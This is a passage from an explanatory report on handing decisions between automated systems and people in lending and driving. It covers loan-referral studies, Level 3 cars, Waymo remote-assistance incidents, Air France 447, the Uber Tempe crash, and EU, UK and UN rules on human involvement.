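- Fair software: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 points

In this example, the reviewers reduce the effect of the software's bias but add their own. They don't show automation bias, but reviewers who ignore most recommendations can still fail to tell good ones from bad ones. A bank that relies on analysts to catch discrimination needs to measure the gap in both the analysts' decisions and the model's.

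People with their own money at stake can discriminate too. Kabir (2023), in *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?*, discusses a study by D'Acunto, Ghosh and Rossi of an Indian platform where individuals lend to each other. Lenders favoured borrowers from their own ethnic group, even though those loans earned lower returns. The bias fell after lenders started using a feature that invested for them automatically. These lenders weren't professional analysts, but their behaviour suggests better financial incentives alone won't remove prejudice from loan decisions.

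The American car-loan experiment offers only weak evidence on this point. The software's lead in profit didn't vary significantly with the share of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the area around the dealership. But that share describes the neighbourhood rather than the applicant, and the comparison leaves out applicants the lender refused.

Encouraging people to question the software may help. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to evaluate recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). It is unclear whether the benefit lasts once the encouragement becomes routine, since Zerilli and colleagues found that training does little to cure complacency.

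### What to tell a reviewer about a deferred case

A lender that refers an application to an analyst must decide whether to show them the model's score. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports experiments on this choice with data from wildlife conservation, not lending. The system deferred cases to people when its predictions were unreliable, and the researchers varied what they told people about the deferral. People were significantly more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction.

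One possible reason is that a prediction on a deferred case is more likely than usual to be wrong, so showing it gives people a poor starting point. People might also look more carefully at a case if they know it was deferred.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested hiding unreliable predictions in a medical task involving acute respiratory failure, which doctors often treat incorrectly. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led to more false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present.

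In lending, the counterpart of a missed illness is an approved applicant who goes on to default, which is usually the more expensive mistake. In the earlier loan example, referring an applicant with a 20% probability of default had an expected loss of 250, with a reviewer who made each kind of mistake 15% of the time. Suppose that hiding the score cuts wrong refusals to 5% but raises wrong approvals to 20%. The reviewer's overall error rate on such applicants falls from 15% to 8%, but the expected loss rises to 260:

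40 + 0.20 × (5,000 × 0.2) + 0.05 × (500 × 0.8) = 260

A lender testing whether to hide the score should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because choosing by overall accuracy would have led to the more expensive option here.

### The people around the analyst

These experiments treat the reviewer as one person with one file. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied how several people and organisations contribute to a consumer loan decision in Germany. They used desk research, roundtable discussions and expert interviews to map the people and technical systems involved. Their paper is part of the same project as HIIG's account of traffic-light ratings.

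Züger and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone who has a significant effect on the quality of decisions, at any stage of the system's life. In the traffic-light process, that could include the front-desk employee who helps fill in the form, as well as the risk analyst. If the employee records that an applicant's income has dropped but not that she is on parental leave, the analyst has the same incomplete information as the model. A mistake in the credit bureau's score, which comes from outside the bank, can also affect both. A study that attributed every bad decision to the analyst would miss these earlier causes.

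The paper builds on nine roles that the legal scholar Crootof identified for humans in automated processes, such as correcting the system or being accountable for its decisions. Züger and colleagues add the role of handling special cases. This describes a yellow application better than correction does, since the software hasn't yet made a decision to correct. They also warn that a bank may include a person mainly to take the blame, without giving them the means to influence the outcome.

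By one definition, a good credit decision must at least be profitable, legal and unlikely to end in default. Other standards, such as non-discrimination, may also matter. Most of the lending experiments measure only profit or repayment, so they can't show whether a human reviewer makes the process fairer or easier for the applicant to understand.

HIIG concludes that human judgement is indispensable in lending, especially in ambiguous cases. Interviews can show where analysts use information that the model lacks, but not how often the analysts' decisions turn out better.

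### Referred car loans before and during the pandemic

The closest evidence on referral comes from American car lenders. Khoei, in *When Models Fail* (2025), explains that the lenders' software refers a case to an analyst when the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or when the data are incomplete or inconsistent, for example if a social security number doesn't match the address. The analyst doesn't see all the factors behind the software's recommendation.

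The analyst can contact the dealer to check doubtful information. She can also approve the loan on conditions, such as a larger down payment, a guarantor or a less expensive car. The deferral rules described earlier assume that a reviewer can only approve or refuse. An analyst who is no better than the model at predicting default could still be worth her cost if she turns bad loans into acceptable ones.

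Some mortgage lenders also use referral to gather more information. Khoei describes a scorecard for loans insured by the US Federal Housing Administration with two outcomes, "Accept" and "Refer". "Refer" means the system doesn't have enough information to decide, so an underwriter has to review the application and collect more documents.

Car lenders differ widely in how much of their underwriting they automate. In Khoei's data on loans that lenders had bundled into securities between January 2019 and September 2020, Capital One, Ford Credit and five other lenders relied entirely on automated underwriting, while Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters. Eight lenders, including Toyota, Honda and BMW, used both.

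At two of those eight, the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of automated underwriting jumps at certain credit scores: by 16 percentage points at 720 for Nissan, and by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700 for Volkswagen. A borrower with a score of 719 is very similar to one with 721, but a person is more likely to decide the first borrower's application. Khoei compared 13,924 loans on either side of these cutoffs, which is much like comparing applicants just inside and just outside a referral band.

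Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated loans near the limits were less likely to default within three years than loans that people had approved. Among loans made in the first three quarters of the pandemic, the automated ones had a default rate 1.8 percentage points higher, a shift of 6.3 points. The average default rate in this sample was 2.9%. This shift was concentrated among borrowers with the lowest incomes, and there was no change among those with the highest.

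Khoei thinks the reversal happened because the models had learned from a stable economy, while people could take account of what was happening around them. The lenders did not significantly change their loan terms or how much they automated, so neither seems to be the cause. But Khoei inferred this explanation from the outcomes and did not observe how the analysts reached their decisions.

The estimate warrants caution because it implies that automation reduced defaults by 4.5 percentage points before the pandemic, which is more than the average default rate of 2.9%. This is possible because the method estimates the effect only for borrowers whose route depends on the limit, and they may be riskier than average. The estimates may also be imprecise. The data also include only approved loans, so analysts who refused more people during the pandemic could look better than the software even if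 many of those refusals were mistakes.

If the result holds more widely, lenders should refer more cases to people when the economy leaves the model's operating domain. This would be hard to do quickly, because every lender would need extra analysts at the same time. Some online lenders to small businesses instead cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 as their models became unreliable, according to work by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz that Khoei cites. That limited the lenders' losses but left businesses without credit during a crisis.

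None of these studies shows whether analysts decide better than a model on the applications that the model refers to them. The car lender in Jansen and colleagues' study assigned cases at random, and the suppliers in Costello and colleagues' study chose their own cases. The borrowers in Khoei's study were close to a referral limit, but the credit score was only one of several reasons for sending a case to an analyst.

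A lender could test this directly by sending a random half of its referred applications to analysts and letting the model decide the rest. It would need about 2,550 approved loans in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 8% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. A large lender could collect that many, but it would have to wait for the loans to be repaid or default. It would also have to compare how many applicants the analysts and the model refused.

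## Handoffs in service in eyes-off cars, robotaxis and aircraft

Most of the evidence on handoffs in service comes from driverless taxis and accident investigations. Privately owned Level 3 cars could have shown how owners respond to takeover requests after months of use, which simulator experiments can't. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold such cars but had withdrawn the option by the middle of 2026, and neither seems to have published how often its customers missed a request.

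### Eyes-off cars on sale

Mercedes-Benz offered its Drive Pilot system on two luxury models, the S-Class and the electric EQS. In Germany, the system worked in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h until Mercedes-Benz announced a new limit of 95 km/h (*Approved*, 2024). The higher speed applied only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle (heise online, *Autonomous driving*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) allowed Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot on certain highways in daylight at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog. Owners had to watch a video about the system before Mercedes-Benz would activate it.

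BMW offered its system, Personal Pilot L3, as an option on the 7 Series. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), the system was for German motorways with separate carriageways and also worked in the dark. BMWBlog reported that it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, or in rainy or wintry conditions below 3°C.

| | Drive Pilot, Germany | Drive Pilot, US | Personal Pilot L3 |
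|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | 64 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Where | Motorways | Some highways in California and Nevada | German motorways |
| Price | From €5,950 | $2,500 a year | €6,000 |
| Distance to a stop if the driver does nothing | 201 m, later 351 m | 219 m | 201 m |

The distances are calculated assuming ten seconds at top speed and then braking at 4 m/s², as in the roadworks example. At 130 km/h, the distance would be 524 metres.

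Mercedes-Benz (2023) describes how Drive Pilot hands control back to the driver. Triggers for a takeover request include ice on the road, a long stretch without readable lane markings, and the siren of an approaching emergency vehicle, which the car detects with microphones. The warning is much like the one in the roadworks example, but the car also gives the reason in a message, or aloud if the driver asks. The displays are turquoise at Level 3 and green at Level 2 to prevent mode confusion.

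The driver has ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop, according to Good Morning America. If the driver still hasn't responded once the car has stopped, it calls an emergency centre and unlocks the doors. The car continues to brake and steer around sudden hazards until the driver takes over or it has stopped. Mercedes-Benz says that, as a principle, the system will not rely on the driver to deal with an urgent danger.

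### Why both companies stopped

In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the revised S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. A Mercedes-Benz spokesman said the company didn't want to offer a system with little benefit for customers, and that a more useful one would follow in two or three years. The company also told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation, under which it would have to certify a Level 3 car state by state.

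BMW dropped its system from the revised 7 Series a few months later. It cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, S&P Global reports.

These are commercial reasons, and neither company cited crashes or drivers who failed to respond. But the cost and the weak demand both result partly from safety engineering. A car that must keep driving for ten seconds after a fault needs backup steering, braking and power. Mercedes-Benz's newer Level 2 system lacks full backups of this kind, and WardsAuto reports that adding them is the main step still needed to reach Level 3. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports Post as saying that not every customer will pay for the extra sensors and safety architecture.

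The narrow operating domain also made the cars less useful. S&P Global writes that these systems deactivated regularly, which disappointed customers. A limit that makes each handoff safer can also cause more handoffs. For example, a commuter in a traffic jam might have to take over when the traffic sped up, again when it started to rain and again before roadworks.

Both companies now concentrate on Level 2. Mercedes-Benz plans to let German and American drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h from the end of 2026, according to WNOZ's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht*. In November, it also received German approval for assisted driving from a starting point to a destination. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports that customers in Stuttgart and Munich will get it first.

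This change doesn't clearly make drivers safer, because a Level 2 driver has to act without a takeover request. Some of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment failed to do that.

Other carmakers still want to sell Level 3 cars. Ford plans an eyes-off system for affordable electric models from 2028, and General Motors and Honda have also announced plans, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE. In December 2025, China's government cleared a Level 3 car for the first time. But Stellantis shelved its programme because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. Industry respondents to a McKinsey survey put the cost of developing a Level 3 motorway system at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

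### Whether to skip Level 3

Some experts think carmakers should go straight from Level 2 to Level 4. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, told Good Morning America that he was sceptical of giving American drivers a Level 3 car because "a lot can happen in 10 seconds".

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, makes a more technical objection in the Reuters report. A Level 3 car has to detect when it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving safely until the driver is ready, which he expects to take at least six seconds and probably much longer. He would rather see Level 4 cars that work in enough conditions to be useful. Christoph Stiller of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology says in WNOZ that the two levels are about equally demanding technically. If so, a company that can build a good Level 3 car may be close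 to building one that doesn't need the driver.

Supporters of Level 3 reply that the car can be safe even if the driver reacts slowly. On a motorway with no pedestrians or junctions, few things require an immediate human response, and Drive Pilot is designed to handle sudden braking or a vehicle cutting in without the driver's help. The driver's job is to take over in an orderly way before the car leaves its operating domain, and the car stops if the driver is too slow.

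The critics' best evidence comes from simulator experiments, in which a minority of drivers were slow to take over and steering was unsteady for half a minute. But many of those experiments tested a harder handoff than the one Mercedes-Benz sold. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, for example, drivers had at most seven seconds to avoid a crash, and the car did not brake for them.

The supporters can cite official approvals and Mercedes-Benz's own simulator tests, which involved more than a thousand people, but that figure doesn't show how many of them took over successfully. Sales were also too limited for the companies' records to reveal much about rare failures, even if they were released.

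This dispute may depend more on speed than on the choice of level. A car that stops in its lane in a traffic jam is surrounded by slow-moving vehicles. On an open motorway, drivers behind it may arrive at 130 km/h, with 4.7 times the kinetic energy they would have at 60 km/h, so F, the loss in the earlier formula when a driver isn't ready, is much higher. A good record in traffic jams would therefore be weak evidence about the system Mercedes-Benz plans next, which is meant for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). So far, there is less evidence for the versions of Level 3 that customers are most likely to want than for any others.

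### How robotaxis ask for help

A Level 4 taxi has no driver, so it relies on remote assistance. At Waymo, remote workers called fleet response agents answer queries from the software while the software continues to control the vehicle.

The answer can be a single word or a suggested path. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

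This arrangement resembles the one that Pugnana and colleagues propose. It avoids the worst problem of a takeover request, because nobody has to get a moving car under control within seconds. But an agent who sees the scene only through cameras still has little situation awareness, and the car may be blocking a lane while it waits.

Robotaxi operators use remote workers to monitor and control vehicles to varying degrees, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. If a remote worker steers the vehicle, the handoff is again a transfer of control, with the added risk that the connection fails or delays the video.

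### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars that stopped abruptly at dead signals, some with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

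Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. They can do this alone but occasionally request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

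That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many signals failed at once that requests for confirmation spiked. A backlog built up and some cars waited longer for an answer, which added to the congestion on already overloaded streets. Police officers had to direct traffic at some intersections.

As the outage continued, the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay home. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid blocking emergency vehicles. It resumed service a day later.

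The 7,000 crossings show that the software could usually handle a dark signal, but not how many cars got stuck or for how long. One stall for every 50 successful crossings would still have meant 140 blocked intersections. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had too few agents for a bad day or no realistic number would have been enough.

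Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives cars information about power outages so they can cross dark signals more decisively. The company also promised better emergency procedures and further training for first responders. The update reduces the number of confirmation requests instead of adding people to answer them. This approach follows from the earlier queueing argument, but it is safe only if the cars can judge dark signals well enough without confirmation.

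Even after an update for power cuts, other events could make many cars send questions to their remote agents at once. After an earthquake, cars might meet debris, closed streets and damaged traffic signals, possibly while the mobile network that connects them to their agents is down. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should require proof that companies can handle that scenario. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. Both want robotaxi companies to be required to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

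### A wrong answer about a school bus

Unlike the late answers during the blackout, an answer in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 came in time but was wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, based partly on video evidence.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with no central barrier. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

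The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and a vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The car had made the right decision before it sent the agent a request for help, and the agent's answer replaced that decision with a wrong one. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause, and the preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered wrongly. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly.

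Even a very reliable agent can leave substantial doubt in such a case. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer correctly 98% of the time (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 such questions, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" to 18 of those. The signals are inactive in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" to 98 of those. Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, so a car that obeys a "No" has about a 16% chance of driving past a bus with active signals.

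A single reply shouldn't be the only safeguard when the two answers have such unequal consequences. Asking a second agent would lower the chance to about 0.4% if both answer "No" and their mistakes are independent. The car could also wait until the bus pulls away, which would take perhaps half a minute.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district reported at least 19 violations around its buses, and a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote workers. The NTSB is investigating another passing, which happened on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The record does not show how many of these cars sent a request to a remote agent first, so the software alone may have caused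 most of the incidents.

### More stoppages, and cars that didn't stop

Waymo's cars continued to block streets in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco officials said police often had to help with stalled robotaxis. City leaders in Austin said Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March.

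On the Fourth of July, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. As they left, robotaxis blocked intersections and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. As in the blackout, one event affected many cars at once, but the city knew the date of this one in advance.

On freeways, some Waymo robotaxis kept going instead of stopping to ask for help. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that at least eight robotaxis drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and within days three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The company then recalled more than 4,400 vehicles, and California barred it from the state's freeways.

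Regulators attributed these incidents to cars that failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't request help with it, even when agents are free. Similarly, the lending system doesn't send the loan application with a mistyped income to a human reviewer, because it doesn't detect the error.

Waymo says that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Both claims could be true even if its handoffs often go wrong, because a stalled car seldom injures anyone and crash rates don't include delays to ambulances. To measure the handoffs, regulators would need to know how many questions the cars send to people, how long the answers take and what share of them are wrong.

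### Air France 447

Airline pilots have more training than motorists and are already at the controls when an autopilot disconnects, but they can still fail to take over safely. This happened on 1 June 2009 to the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012.

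Two co-pilots were in charge at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, a few minutes after the captain had left the cockpit to rest, when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 second | A co-pilot says that he has the controls |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
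| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins and sounds for 54 seconds without a break |
| About 65 seconds | The aircraft reaches its highest point, near 38,000 feet |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns |
| 263 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

The pilot took the controls almost at once, so this handoff went well by the usual measure, takeover time. But he raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, he needed to lower the nose. BEA found that the crew never recognised the stall. All 228 people on board died.

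The probes were blocked for only about a minute. If the pilots had kept attitude and engine power steady, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the airspeed readings returned. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude, which fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no display showed this clearly. The loss of reliable speed data had switched off the automatic protection against stalling. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the system treated the data as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm.

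The investigation shows in detail how a prompt takeover can end in disaster, but not how often that happens. BEA also studied about a dozen earlier flights on which airspeed readings failed in a similar way, and those crews kept control. Dividing one crash by the number of known incidents wouldn't give a failure rate, because crews may not have reported every uneventful incident.

### The test car in Tempe

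On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee in the driver's seat, who was the only fallback, was supposed to watch the road continuously and intervene if the system made a mistake.

The NTSB's report of 2019 reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

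| Time relative to the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification changes several times, including to a bicycle |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system determines that a collision is imminent but delays its response |
| About 1 second before | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
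| 0.02 seconds before | The operator turns the wheel |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. When it finally detected the danger, it suppressed any response for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had added to prevent unnecessary braking after false alarms. They had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies.

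The alert gave the operator 0.2 seconds to take over, less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. It couldn't have worked as a handoff, however attentive the operator was.

An operator watching the road wouldn't have needed the alert. The car covered about 110 metres in the 5.6 seconds after the first detection, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

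The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A second person in the car might have noticed that the operator was looking at a phone.

One crash can't show how many other operators were looking away from the road when nobody was crossing it. Uber could have found out, because its cars recorded the operators, but the NTSB found that the company rarely checked the recordings.

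## What the law requires of handoffs in lending and driving

Laws on handoffs have to settle who must act when a machine can't handle a situation, and who is responsible if nobody does. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors decided that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the crash in Tempe. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

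Lending law tends to give the applicant access to a human, usually after the software has decided, while driving law tends to require that the car stay safe if the human doesn't respond. Most of the texts fit this pattern, but both fields have exceptions.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that software makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.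 The lender normally has one month to act on a request.

Under the definitions used here, this is a right of appeal, because the software has already refused the loan and the employee who reviews it may override the refusal. In a referral, if an analyst really decides a yellow application, the decision isn't solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't cover it. Lenders therefore have a legal reason to involve a person, even one who does very little. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines from 2018, which require the involvement to be more than token and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

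In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

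The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in granting, refusing or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's decision counted, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the bureau would have no duty to.

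The judgment does not set a percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score probably meets the test, but one that asks them for payslips and then refuses 60 may not. The test depends on what lenders do with the score, so adding an analyst who nearly always follows it does not change the result.

The ruling puts the duties of Article 22 on the bureau. But a SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry, not grant the loan, and probably knows nothing about the applicant's parental leave. The applicant may therefore need one person at the bureau and another at the bank.

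An appeal is also of little use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute. In a later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied, and that giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be acceptable. If the applicant on parental leave learns that she would have passed with last year's income, she knows what to tell the reviewer.

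### Two newer European laws

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) goes further than Article 22. It gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an analyst took part. The consumer can demand a clear explanation from the lender, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her about this right. The rules cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and member states must apply them from 20 November 2026.

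The AI Act regulates the design of the software instead of giving applicants another appeal. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

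A lender could meet the oversight duty with a small team that monitors the system as a whole and never decides an individual application. The Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so some of the if-then systems HIIG described may fall outside the Act even though the directive still applies to them.

The United States is the clearest case of lending law that doesn't guarantee applicants access to a person. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons, but it doesn't require the lender to let her speak to anyone who can change the decision.

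### What counts as a human in the United Kingdom

The UK has replaced the Article 22 it inherited with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). Lenders no longer need one of the three EU exceptions to make an ordinary automated decision, although strict conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The regulator describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026). A lender must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

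These safeguards depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
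- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks don't count, because some decisions never receive one. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. So in the traffic-light process, a red rejection would not become a human decision just because a front-desk employee helped fill in the form. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has a person review a limit only if the customer complains. That review is a safeguard, but it doesn't count as involvement in the original decision.

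The draft is less clear about scorecards. The ICO says a system isn't making a decision when it applies a rule that a human has already set, such as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card. A lender might claim that its cut-off is also such a rule, since people chose the points and the limit. But a scorecard seems much closer to software that judges a tenant's payment history and landlord ratings, which the ICO treats as making a decision because it evaluates personal information.

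Organisations should also keep a record of how the human took part. A log with times and reasons would at least expose an analyst who rejects 40 files in 10 minutes.

This guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still marked the text as a draft in June. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Lenders can use the draft to predict how the regulator will interpret the law, but the criteria may change.

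The table applies the three sets of rules to an applicant whom a lender refuses.

| How the lender refuses her | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive | UK, Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software refuses her alone | Right to human intervention | Right to human intervention | Right to human intervention |
| An analyst confirms the software's refusal without reading the file | Probably the same right | Same right | Same right |
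| An analyst reviews the file properly and refuses her | No right under this article | Same right | No right under these articles |

In the middle row, the applicant has to find out that nobody read her file before she can use the right under Article 22 or the UK rules, but she doesn't need to know this to use her right under the directive.

Reviewing refusals only when applicants ask has an advantage over reviewing all of them, because the people who ask may tend to be those with something to add, like the suppliers who adjusted a model's recommendations. An applicant knows, for example, whether her drop in income is temporary. But people who understand their rights and have time to write to a bank will also ask more often, and they aren't necessarily the ones the model misjudged.

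If nobody at the bank acts on the request, the automatic refusal stands. The applicant can complain to a regulator or sue, but none of these laws requires the bank to lend to her while she waits. The law can't allow a default like that in a car.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires when nobody answers

The UN's regulation on automated lane keeping entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record (2020). The roadworks example followed the regulation's usual sequence: a takeover request, a stronger warning within four seconds, and a stopping manoeuvre after at least ten seconds. The ten-second minimum doesn't apply to every event.

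| Event | When the request must start | When the stopping manoeuvre may start |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance, such as a motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the exit | After 10 seconds |
| Not known in advance, such as roadworks or bad weather | On detection | After 10 seconds |
| Failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection | After 10 seconds |
| Severe failure, such as loss of power or brakes | Immediately on detection | Immediately |

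In the last case, the United Nations regulation allows for the possibility that the system may no longer meet its requirements, but the system must still aim to hand over safely. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which severe failures lead to an immediate stop.

The regulation also requires a request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving, but doesn't define how long that is. The ten-second minimum only sets how long the car must wait for the driver to respond. It doesn't guarantee that a driver who responds will be steering steadily by then.

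The car must stop in the place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances. That may be an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or, failing those, its own lane. Regulators originally capped these systems at 60 km/h. A system may now go faster only if it can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre. This only partly addresses the danger of a car stopped on an open motorway, because the car may change lanes only if that lowers the risk. In dense traffic, or with a failed sensor, it may still stop in a live lane.

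Other provisions protect a driver who does respond. Automatic emergency braking must stay available after the system switches off. The car may reduce its steering support gradually, but it may not switch to a Level 2 feature by itself. That restriction prevents a driver from taking the wheel and wrongly assuming that the car is still managing its speed.

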